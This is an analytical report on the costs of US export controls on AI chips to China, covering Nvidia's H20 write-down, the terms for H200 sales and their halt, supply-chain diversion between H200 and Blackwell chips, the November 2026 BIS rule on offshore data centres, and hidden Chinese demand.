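Nvidia reported that it couldn't ship $2.5 billion of chips in the quarter to 27 April and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter, a total of about $10.5 billion. At $8 billion a quarter, losses would have reached $15 billion about seven weeks later, so Huang's figure is about right for the first five months of the ban. Adding the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the weeks before the ban also gives $15.1 billion, but those sales weren't lost.

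The write-down provides another rough check. The customer outside China paid about $3.60 for every dollar of write-down that Nvidia reversed. At that ratio, the goods behind the whole $4.5 billion charge would have sold for about $16 billion. This is probably too high, since part of the charge was for components, not finished chips. Still, $15 billion is a believable estimate of what Nvidia could have earned from the H20s it had already made or ordered parts for.

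Adding the write-off to the lost sales, which Huang mentioned together, would count the same chips twice. If Nvidia had sold $15 billion of H20s that cost $4.5 billion to make, it would have made a profit of $10.5 billion. With no sales, it lost the $4.5 billion. The difference is $15 billion, which already includes the write-off.

The H20 is a real example of the costliest case in the earlier model, in which the vendor has already made the chips and no other buyer wants them. Nvidia lost nearly all of the chips' sales value, and American buyers got nothing useful.

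It is less clear how long the American ban kept causing the loss. Washington began to license H20 sales in July 2025, and a few Chinese customers had received licences by late August, according to Fortune (2025). But the large orders Nvidia hoped for never came. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors. By then Beijing had turned against the chip, and it might have done so even if Washington had never restricted sales.

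### The terms for selling the H200

Nvidia developed the H200 for customers everywhere, so unlike the H20, it could readily be sold outside China. When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, the worry was that American customers wouldn't get enough of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to prevent this with its rule of January 2026. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that:

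- filling the Chinese order won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times;
- the order won't take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users;
- its total exports of the product to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

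The exporter also has to rule out military users, describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and have an American laboratory test a sample from each shipment. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

The 50% cap is measured in TPP, which for a single chip model is equivalent to counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to the United States, which gives a cap of roughly 790,000 H200s. Allowing for errors in the sales data, IFP put the cap at no more than about a million. The cap can hardly grow, because American companies have almost stopped buying H200s.

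The foundry condition is strict because it protects "advanced-node" chips, which include phone processors, gaming GPUs and some memory as well as accelerators. Read literally, it forbids an H200 order that displaces a batch of phone processors for American users. Nvidia can say what it would have done with its own share of TSMC's capacity, but it doesn't know what TSMC would have made for Apple or Broadcom. IFP therefore recommended that BIS ask TSMC and the memory makers directly. The rule lets BIS check an exporter's claims by any method it chooses.

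### From approval to halt

In December 2025 Nvidia told Chinese customers that it would send them 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February and start taking orders for newly made ones in the spring, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By the end of the month Chinese customers had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, including about 100,000 combined with an ordinary processor, and it asked TSMC to make more. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the sales would "have no impact" on the company's ability to supply American customers.

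All this happened before China had agreed to let the chips in. In January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted, according to the CSIS commentary. Nvidia kept making them and had produced about 250,000 more by early March, when it reportedly stopped and moved the capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips. Less than a month later Huang said that China had approved some purchases and that production for Chinese customers was restarting.

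The approvals for H200 sales to China were narrow. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent. American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers in all.

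By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and others had got small quantities through intermediaries.

On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The American government had tightened its rules on chip exports the day before. But Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*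 (2026).

According to Financial Express (2026), the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia hasn't said how much of it came from the H200, though some reports described it all as H200 sales. If it was all H200s at the reported price of about $27,000 each, Nvidia sold around 89,000 chips.

The Hong Kong stock is much larger. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales. It isn't clear from the reports who owns them. If Chinese companies or middlemen have already paid, they bear the cost of the delay. If Nvidia still owns them, it may have to write them down as it did the H20s. Nvidia's average margin suggests the chips cost about $6,750 each to make, so the write-down would be around $4 billion, close to the H20 charge. Nvidia doesn't seem to have taken a charge of that size by October, because it would have lowered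 that quarter's gross margin by more than three percentage points, and the margin hardly changed.

Even a $4 billion write-down would matter less to Nvidia now than the H20 charge did in 2025. The H20 charge was about 10% of a quarter's revenue, and this one would be less than 4%. The H200 should also be easier to sell elsewhere than the H20 was, because it is a full-strength chip and its rental prices were still rising in the autumn of 2026.

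Nvidia's sales doubled over a year in which its Chinese customers received only a small fraction of the chips they had ordered. But Beijing did most of the blocking, so the episode can't show what an American ban on H200s would have cost.

### Did American companies want the stock?

IFP's March report proposes a test for whether selling an H200 to China takes a chip away from an American customer. Under this test, the sale of an existing chip counts as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought it at the price offered to the Chinese buyer.

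By that standard, IFP found only weak public evidence of diversion. Nvidia's large unsold stock suggested that few American companies wanted more H200s at the going price. Whether any would have taken them at the Chinese price depends on private negotiations. IFP wanted BIS to make exporters disclose their order books, delivery times and prices, and to consider counting missing information against them.

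IFP also argued that American buyers can lose out even when there are enough chips for everyone. Suppose BIS lets Nvidia export 780,000 chips from a stock of 950,000. That leaves 170,000 in the United States, but an American company that can only get them at $32,000 each is still at a disadvantage to a Chinese company paying $27,000.

The single-customer standard seems too strict a measure of harm, because when every buyer negotiates its own price, someone would nearly always take a few chips at a little less than they were quoted. The standard also goes beyond the rule, which forbids delaying American orders but doesn't require matching prices. A more useful measure is the number of chips American companies would have bought. In early 2026 that was probably a small part of the stock, because most of them were waiting for Blackwells.

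H200 rents rose during 2026, so some companies that turned the chip down in January might have wanted it by October. Yet 600,000 H200s stayed in Hong Kong and did very little computing. Perhaps no one elsewhere offered enough, or perhaps the owners were still hoping for Beijing's approval, since H200 servers were selling in China for about three times what they had a year before.

### What a new H200 takes away

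Making new H200s, however, uses up inputs that other chips need. IFP says production for China diverts capacity from American customers when the chips for the two markets share an input, that input is scarce, and the supplier would otherwise have used it for an American order. It thought all three conditions very probably held in 2026.

To estimate how much the United States could lose, IFP looked at high-bandwidth memory. An H200 carries six stacks of a type called HBM3e, each eight memory chips high. Nvidia's newer B200 carries eight of the same stacks. If the memory makers can't produce any more of them, then for every H200:

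B200s forgone = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion, so:

Computing power forgone = 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations a second

Ratio of American loss to Chinese gain = 3,375 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

On these assumptions, making 100,000 H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s, and the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 would have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, equal to about 5% of the data-centre chips it sold in its 2026 financial year.

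IFP presents this ratio as an upper bound and assumes that every freed stack goes into a B200 for an American customer. But only about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If 75% of the forgone B200s would have gone there, the ratio drops to 1.3. If fewer than about 59% would have gone there, China gains more computing power than the United States loses.

The result also depends on which input is scarcest. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one. If wafers rather than memory were the limit, each H200 would displace half a B200, and the ratio would be about 1.1.

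A chip's memory matters as well as its peak arithmetic. Both chips use the same memory stacks, so the United States gives up exactly as much memory as China gets. The exchange is uneven only in arithmetic, because the B200 does more of it with each stack. For work that depends mainly on how much memory a system has, the exchange is about even.

The loss to the United States is larger in comparisons with other chips. IFP calculates that an H200 displaces nearly twice its own computing power if it is made instead of AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium 3, and about 2.6 times if it is made instead of Microsoft's Maia 200. But these chips don't use exactly the same memory stacks as the H200, so an H200 displaces them only if memory makers change what they produce. Two of them also use a slightly different 8-bit number format, which makes the comparison less exact.

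Who bears the loss depends on how Nvidia gets the inputs. If it makes H200s within the capacity it has already booked, its own customers get fewer Blackwells and Rubins. Every major American cloud company buys those chips, but a company like xAI, which uses almost nothing else, would be hurt most. If Nvidia books extra capacity, other companies that need the same inputs get less. Google might get fewer TPUs, which would leave Anthropic, which rents them, with less computing power. Or Apple might get fewer processors, and the United States would lose some phones but no AI computing.

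### Are the supply chains separate?

In the CSIS commentary, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell rejects the idea that H200s for China come at the expense of American customers. He argues mainly that the H200 and the Vera Rubin have different supply chains. TSMC makes the H200's processor on its 4nm process and the Rubin's on its 3nm process. The two chips also use different kinds of CoWoS packaging and generations of memory. Howell concludes that there is "no practical way to shift production" from one to the other and that Nvidia can make both.

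Howell adds that Nvidia was already prioritizing its newer chips, partly because American and Chinese rules kept interrupting H200 production and partly because the tariff made Chinese sales less attractive. Howell also argues against letting the government direct what a private company makes, an objection that would apply even if the supply chains overlapped completely.

The facts about the two chips are mostly right, but the comparison leaves out Blackwell. In early 2026 Blackwell was the chip American customers were waiting for, and it has much more in common with the H200 than Rubin does. IFP's 1.7 figure comes from a comparison with a Blackwell chip, so the differences between the H200 and Rubin don't affect it.

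| Input | H200 | B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | TSMC 4nm (4N) | TSMC 4nm (4NP) | TSMC 3nm |
| Memory | HBM3e, eight high | HBM3e, eight high | HBM4 |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |

Even the Rubin's inputs are less separate than the table shows, because the same machines often make different products. TSMC's 3nm and 4nm processes, as noted earlier, share most of their tools. SK Hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, each use one process to make the memory chips for both HBM3e and HBM4. CoWoS-S places the chips on a single sheet of silicon and CoWoS-L connects them with small silicon bridges, but the two share some equipment. Nvidia announced in early 2025 that it would move capacity from one to the other.

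If Nvidia gave the H200's capacity to Vera Rubin in March, as reported, it had some practical way to do so, which counts against Howell's argument. But the reports don't say which inputs moved. TSMC can't turn a 4nm line into a 3nm one in a few weeks, so Nvidia may only have changed its plans for later in the year. The switch is good evidence that the two chips compete for capacity, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly one can replace the other.

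### How long it takes to switch

Much of the disagreement depends on how long Nvidia has to redirect production. Within a few weeks, it can redirect only parts that fit more than one chip. It can put the H200's memory stacks into B200s without any supplier changing anything, but it can't put them into Rubins. It can only finish half-finished H200 processors as H200s. Over this period, IFP is right about the B200 and Howell is right about the Rubin.

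Over several months to a year, memory and packaging become more interchangeable. If an H200 order is large and lasts long enough, it can lead memory makers to shift production from HBM4 to HBM3e when they next negotiate volumes. Packaging can change at a similar speed. Analysts expected CoWoS-L to rise from 35% to 45% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in a single quarter of 2025.

Wafer production probably takes longest to adjust. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell processors on closely related 4nm processes, and it can switch between them by changing settings such as temperature and pressure. Rubin uses a 3nm process, so making more Rubins means converting 4nm lines. A steady flow of H200 orders could lead TSMC to convert fewer lines, but the resulting drop in Rubin output might not appear until a year or more later, so a licence officer who looked only at current delivery times would miss it.

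Large customers typically start talking to TSMC two or three years before production. They reserve capacity and decide much later which chips to make with it, so capacity booked for one chip can still be used to make another.

Over a still longer period, suppliers can build more capacity. In *Jensen Huang*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Nvidia's chief executive on whether chip manufacturing could keep up with demand. Huang replied that more chip or packaging capacity was a "2-3 year problem". If he is right, Chinese orders that suppliers could count on from 2029 might lead them to build extra plants, and filling those orders needn't reduce supply to American customers. But suppliers would have to trust that neither government would cancel the orders, and the past two years have given them little reason to.

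Some inputs may stop being scarce sooner. In the same interview, Huang said that packaging was in "fairly good shape", although in July TSMC's chief executive still called it a limit on customers' growth. Nvidia is paying for more packaging, and the substrate maker Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Packaging may also have been the weakest part of IFP's case from the start. IFP notes that an American company, Amkor, was packaging most of the H200s for China, which reduced the work for TSMC's own lines.

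One scarce shared input is enough to cause diversion, however, and Nvidia's growing multi-year memory contracts suggest that memory still qualified in November 2026.

On balance, IFP has the better argument about the H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026. Those H200s used the same memory as a chip that American customers were waiting for, and the memory makers had sold out. The American loss was probably smaller than 1.7 times what China stood to gain, because some of the displaced chips would have gone to other countries. Since most of the H200s didn't reach China that year, their inputs may have produced little useful computing in either country.

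The calculation would be different for H200s made now. Nvidia's current Blackwell Ultra, the B300, has 50% more memory than the B200, so the memory in one H200 would be enough for only half of a B300. The B300 also uses taller memory stacks, so Nvidia can't simply use the H200's stacks in it. Google's seventh-generation TPU uses the same stacks as the H200, but Google would have to buy them. The immediate cost of making another H200 is therefore probably lower than it was in early 2026, although competition for wafers and memory production continues.

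A vendor could avoid most of this competition by making a chip for the restricted market on an older process with idle capacity. Patel asked whether Nvidia might return to TSMC's 7nm process to get around the shortage. Huang said that redesigning a modern chip for an old process would take more research and development than anyone could afford, and that he would do it only if capacity were never going to grow. Such a chip would also need memory, and if only the restricted market wanted it, the vendor would be in the same position as Nvidia was with the H20.

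## What happened when the United States tightened its rules in November 2026?

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop data centres in other countries from renting large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. The next day Nvidia raised its growth forecast. This is roughly what one would expect if a sold-out vendor loses little when a government closes part of its market. But Nvidia learned of the rule only the night before it published its results, and operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the evidence so far consists of forecasts.

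### What the rule changed

American rules already required a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, or to any buyer in about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rules didn't stop a cloud company in Singapore from buying the chips, installing them in Malaysia and renting them to a Chinese company. Jacobs reported in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies had increasingly trained their newest models this way since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

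The new rule covers how the chips are used as well as who buys them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. If the data centre won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

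It takes about 750 H100s to reach the limit, but far fewer of the newer chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them, or 42 eight-chip servers, are enough. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. An operator needs a licence if it starts renting them to Chinese companies and passes the limit (National Law Review, 2026). Operators already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as choosing which products to show a shopper, is exempt if the company files a notice with BIS.

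A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

BIS says it will review applications case by case, so operators are unsure what it will allow. "No one knows how to apply for this licence", a cloud executive said in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The rule also has a large gap, because Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

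### Two forecasts that seem to conflict

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the 2028 financial year from about 70% to about 75% on 17 November, in the same call in which it announced the halt in H200 sales to China.

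Nvidia's implied revenue for the 2028 financial year rose by about $41 billion, because both the expected growth rate and the 2027 base were higher. Nvidia's results for three quarters and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $424 billion for 2027, and growth of 75% would bring that to $741 billion. Before the results, analysts' average forecasts, as given in *NVIDIA-Aktie Prognose* (2026), implied about $412 billion for 2027, and growth of 70% would have brought that to $700 billion. The increase came just as Jefferies warned that $44 billion to $62 billion was in doubt.

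Both forecasts can be right if Jefferies counted the sales that depended on Chinese users and Nvidia counted its total sales after other customers bought the chips instead. Suppose Nvidia can supply $741 billion of products in 2028, and customers want $850 billion at its current prices. If the rule removes $62 billion of orders, $788 billion remain. Nvidia still sells all $741 billion, and its unmet orders fall from $109 billion to $47 billion.

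Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave much the same explanation. According to udn, she said on 1 December that some large cloud companies might have planned to provide computing power to Chinese customers, but that most had told Nvidia other customers wanted it. The Business Times also reported her saying that cloud companies were largely finding other demand.

Jefferies' Nvidia analyst, Blayne Curtis, doesn't seem to have expected total revenue to fall either. After the results, he wrote that demand was stable and estimates were rising, according to dpa-AFX's *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026). Still, the press reports describe the bank's $44–62 billion figure as a reduction in revenue, so the bank may have doubted that Nvidia could replace every order.

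Other analysts estimated how much of Nvidia's business was exposed. UBS's Timothy Arcuri thought export controls put up to 10% of revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*. A few days before the rule came out, Baird put Nvidia's exposure to sales channels that might cut their orders at 10% to 30%, according to Business Today's *Nvidia saga*. Jefferies estimated the exposure at 6% to 8% of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for 2028.

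Nvidia can replace those sales only if real demand exceeds supply by at least as much. The Taiwanese brokerage cited earlier forecast a gap of 15% to 20% between TSMC's demand and supply in 2027. If Nvidia's gap is similar, losing sales at the top of Jefferies' range would close about half of it. Nvidia might then lose no revenue in 2028, but it would have a much smaller backlog to protect it if American demand weakened or many of the orders turned out to be duplicates.

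Two banks' estimates together suggest that the new rules affect only about 2% to 3% of the world's working data-centre capacity. DBS, a Singaporean bank, estimates that the five newly restricted countries have 7% to 9% of that capacity, according to The Business Times' *Chilling effect*. The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of capacity in the four Asian ones is linked to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. But these figures include ordinary data centres, and China's share of the region's AI chips may well be higher. There were also many tenants that Natixis couldn't identify. If all of them were Chinese, the 32% would become 63%.

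### What Nvidia's forecast can't show

Nobody knows what Nvidia would have forecast without the rule. It might have forecast growth of 80%, although stronger demand alone is no reason for a company to expect higher revenue when it can already sell more than it can make. Nvidia's forecast depends mostly on how much it can get from suppliers. Its supply commitments rose by $111 billion in the quarter to October, which could explain the higher forecast on its own. The higher forecast is therefore consistent with the rule costing Nvidia nothing, but it is weak evidence that it did.

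Nvidia also has an interest in reassuring its investors, and Kress was speaking to them both times. But Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) says that Nvidia had warned Washington that the restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster. Saying that a rule won't reduce its revenue weakens a company's case for relaxing the rule, which makes Kress's claim somewhat more believable.

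If Nvidia had been charging close to the market-clearing price, any damage from the rule might show up in its prices before its revenue, as in the earlier model. NDTV Profit's *Momentum Is Real* reports that Nvidia still expects the 72% to 73% gross margin it forecast in August for the 2028 financial year, so it evidently wasn't planning large discounts.

Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum is less confident about Nvidia's margins. He argued in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus* that they could fall sharply if Chinese customers had been using a disproportionate amount of computing power at peak prices. But the cloud companies that rented out the chips collected those prices, so Nvidia would lose money only if these companies then offered less for new chips. That could take a while because other buyers are waiting.

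The best direct evidence that other customers are taking over the capacity comes from the rental market. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, said that cloud companies in Asia with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. They can do this without shipping the servers, because American developers can train models on servers in Malaysia, as Chinese developers could.

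The 7% fall in B300 rents by late November fits this account, but rents had already started to fall in October. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. If the region's operators had been dumping a huge amount of computing power on a market with few other buyers, rents would probably have fallen further.

Some operators are selling the chips themselves. Chen reports in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that thousands of B300s need new buyers, and that Nvidia's loss depends on who those buyers are. A cloud company that couldn't get enough chips might take the B300s and keep its existing orders with Nvidia. Another might buy them instead of chips it had planned to order next quarter, in which case Nvidia would sell less even if every B300 were resold.

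### How much Chinese demand was hidden?

Nvidia sorts revenue by the location of the direct buyer's headquarters, so its accounts are a poor guide to how much it depended on Chinese users. Aivres, a server maker in San Jose, California, counts as an American customer, but between December 2024 and January 2026 it supplied $4 billion of products to the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company at the centre of an American smuggling investigation. Cingari's *Huang Is Out of the Game* takes the figure from trade records collected by Culper Research.

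Culper estimated that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the 2026 financial year, much of it through intermediaries in South-East Asia. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to profit if people believed this. The Wall Street Journal put China-linked revenue at $12.4 billion for the six months to July 2026, or about 7% of the total, and said billions more might be traceable to Chinese customers through intermediaries, according to 24h's *Jensen Huang xây mạng lưới chục tỷ USD né lệnh cấm*.

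Kress told CNBC that about 10% of Nvidia's shipments went to China, all for gaming, cars and workstations, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. She can't have meant 10% of revenue, because that would have been $11.6 billion in the latest quarter, and Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres was only $8.2 billion.

Megaspeed's records show how large the rental business was. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which cover $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit*. One is for a $1.52 billion order of 440 systems with Blackwell chips, involving an Alibaba subsidiary. The records don't show who used the computing power or that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but on 23 November the US government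 put it on a trade blacklist.

Smuggled chips are even harder to count than rented ones. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip from the earlier rental example, that would be about 1.1 million H200s. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* reports a much lower estimate from Jefferies, of no more than 240,000 chips since 2024.

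SemiAnalysis supports its estimate with a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. SemiAnalysis concludes that many servers reach China through other countries, and that a substantial share of them are AI servers, because the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures is far too high for ordinary servers. It values the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

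The mismatch is good evidence of a large indirect trade, but it can't show how much of it is illegal. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely, and the ratio of 75 is high partly because Taiwan reports so little direct trade. Outsiders can't easily check SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt estimate because it relies on private data. The $11 billion could also be too low. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and SemiAnalysis thinks that more chips reach China through the United States than by any other route.

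Evidence from China also suggests that Nvidia's chips are still common there. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia made 34% of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia said in August that it was effectively shut out of the country's data-centre market. The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* reports this, along with a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents that found projects worth $3.2 billion designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only plans.

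Hidden demand makes Jefferies' forecast more plausible, since the sales at risk could be much larger than the Chinese sales in Nvidia's accounts. It also makes the rule a worse test of what losing Chinese customers costs Nvidia. Some of the chips that Nvidia says are going to other customers may still serve Chinese users, through smugglers, leases in the United States or data centres in countries the rule doesn't name. UDN's *失去免死金牌？* reports that Vietnam was already becoming a new centre for the industry. If much of the demand simply moved to these channels, Nvidia's steady sales would show that Chinese users were getting around the restriction, rather than that losing them costs Nvidia little.

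### Who bore the costs?

Other companies in the supply chain have already suffered losses, even if Nvidia suffers none. CNA reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that Dell and Supermicro then told their customers. If Nvidia had already sold the chips to a server maker, it has recorded the revenue and the server maker is left with the stock. Chen notes that Nvidia would be affected later if server makers delayed their next orders.

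Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are in a worse position, because many borrowed heavily to build. Natixis cites a cost model in which an operator that financed a cluster of B200s mostly with debt has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing one large tenant, or waiting a few months for a licence, could cause such an operator to lose money. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) reports that several loans ran into trouble within days of the rule.

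| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Lenders are reviewing it |
| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | ByteDance | Lenders put it on hold |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund declined to take part |

Lenders that have already paid out can't easily withdraw. Operators in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and Natixis found that South-East Asian banks provided at least 31% of that money.

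It isn't always clear whether the rule caused a particular loss. DayOne, an operator whose largest customer is ByteDance, told lenders in late November that it was ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which rented 18 megawatts. It had also put a planned share sale of up to $5 billion on hold. But Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026) reports that DayOne was already reconsidering the sale in October, when data-centre companies' shares were falling. DayOne decided to end the Megaspeed contracts one day after the blacklisting, which was a separate measure from the rule.

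Other operators expect little harm. Digital Realty said so many companies wanted space in its next Singapore data centre that it had to choose between them. Keppel, another Singapore operator, didn't expect a significant effect. American hyperscalers may even benefit, because they can still bring chips into the region without a licence while their local competitors wait for one.

Chinese companies lost access to computing power they had planned to use. Rented capacity abroad made up an estimated 23% of China's total in 2026 and had been expected to reach 32% in 2027, according to IFP figures cited by Natixis. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

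Most of these losses fall outside the United States, so the measure of national loss used earlier leaves them out. It also leaves out losses at American companies such as Dell and Supermicro, because it counts only the vendor and the buyers.

Nvidia's shareholders lost far more on paper than any operator, but little of that loss can be traced to the rule. The company had already lost $1.58 trillion of market value over 26 trading days before BIS released the rule, according to *Nvidia saga*. In that period, Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy became public, and investors worried that American states would pause data-centre construction. Huang resigned on 12 November, four days before the rule came out. Nvidia's shares were up about 3% in premarket trading the morning after its results, but investors were reacting to record revenue as well as to the new rule, so the rise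 can't show what they thought the rule would cost.

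## Can sales lost today cost more later?

The losses counted so far all occur within a year or so of a restriction. Many opponents of export controls think the larger cost comes later. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, for example, argues that Chinese investment in chips is reducing the market share of American companies, which need the revenue to develop their next generation of technology.

The full argument has five steps:

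1. The vendor loses revenue, so it spends less on research.
2. Chinese chipmakers get a home market without their strongest competitor.
3. They make more chips, and learn to make them better and more cheaply.
4. Developers write software for Chinese chips and stop depending on Nvidia's.
5. Chinese vendors start to win customers in other countries.

Some of these steps could happen without the others. Chinese chipmakers might catch up even if Nvidia never cut its research budget.

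### Does Nvidia need the money for research?

Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier, according to NVIDIA (2026). That was less than 8% of its revenue. The share had already fallen from 14.2% in the 2024 financial year to 8.6% in the 2026 financial year, because sales grew much faster than the research budget.

In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on research, sales and administration. Its operating income after those costs was $77.5 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends (all three figures are from NVIDIA). It also owned stakes worth $109.7 billion in other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Those stakes would pay for more than four years of research at the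 April rate.

In the one-year model, a vendor that was sold out at the market-clearing price lost about 11% of its profit. For Nvidia, that would have been about $8 billion in the October quarter. It could have covered the loss by returning $20 billion to shareholders instead of $28 billion, without dismissing any engineers. Nvidia's research probably depends more on how many good chip designers it can hire and how soon TSMC's next manufacturing process is ready than on that profit.

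Companies also do research because they expect to sell the results, so a smaller market can weaken their incentive even if they have plenty of cash. An improvement that adds $1,000 to the value of a chip is worth $5 billion if the vendor sells 5 million chips and $4 billion if it sells 4 million. But a sold-out vendor sells as many chips after a ban as before, so its incentive hardly changes until supply catches up with demand.

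ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) makes the opposite case by modelling American chip companies' loss of access to Chinese commercial markets. A complete break would cost them $77 billion in sales at first and cut their research spending by 24%, or about $14 billion, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. Research spending would fall by 18 cents for every dollar of lost sales, more than twice what Nvidia spends on research per dollar of revenue.

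ITIF's scenario covers all chips, including ordinary ones that companies in South Korea, Europe and Taiwan also make. It is a better guide to the market for ordinary chips than to the market for accelerators. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by $59 billion in the year to October 2026. The argument about research funding may also apply to smaller accelerator vendors, which have much less spare cash.

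### What earlier controls did to American companies

Two studies of earlier controls seem to reach opposite conclusions. Andreas Schumacher's CSIS paper, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, looked at the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares in September 2024. It used managers' statements to investors to sort the companies into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and those affected by neither. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each event.

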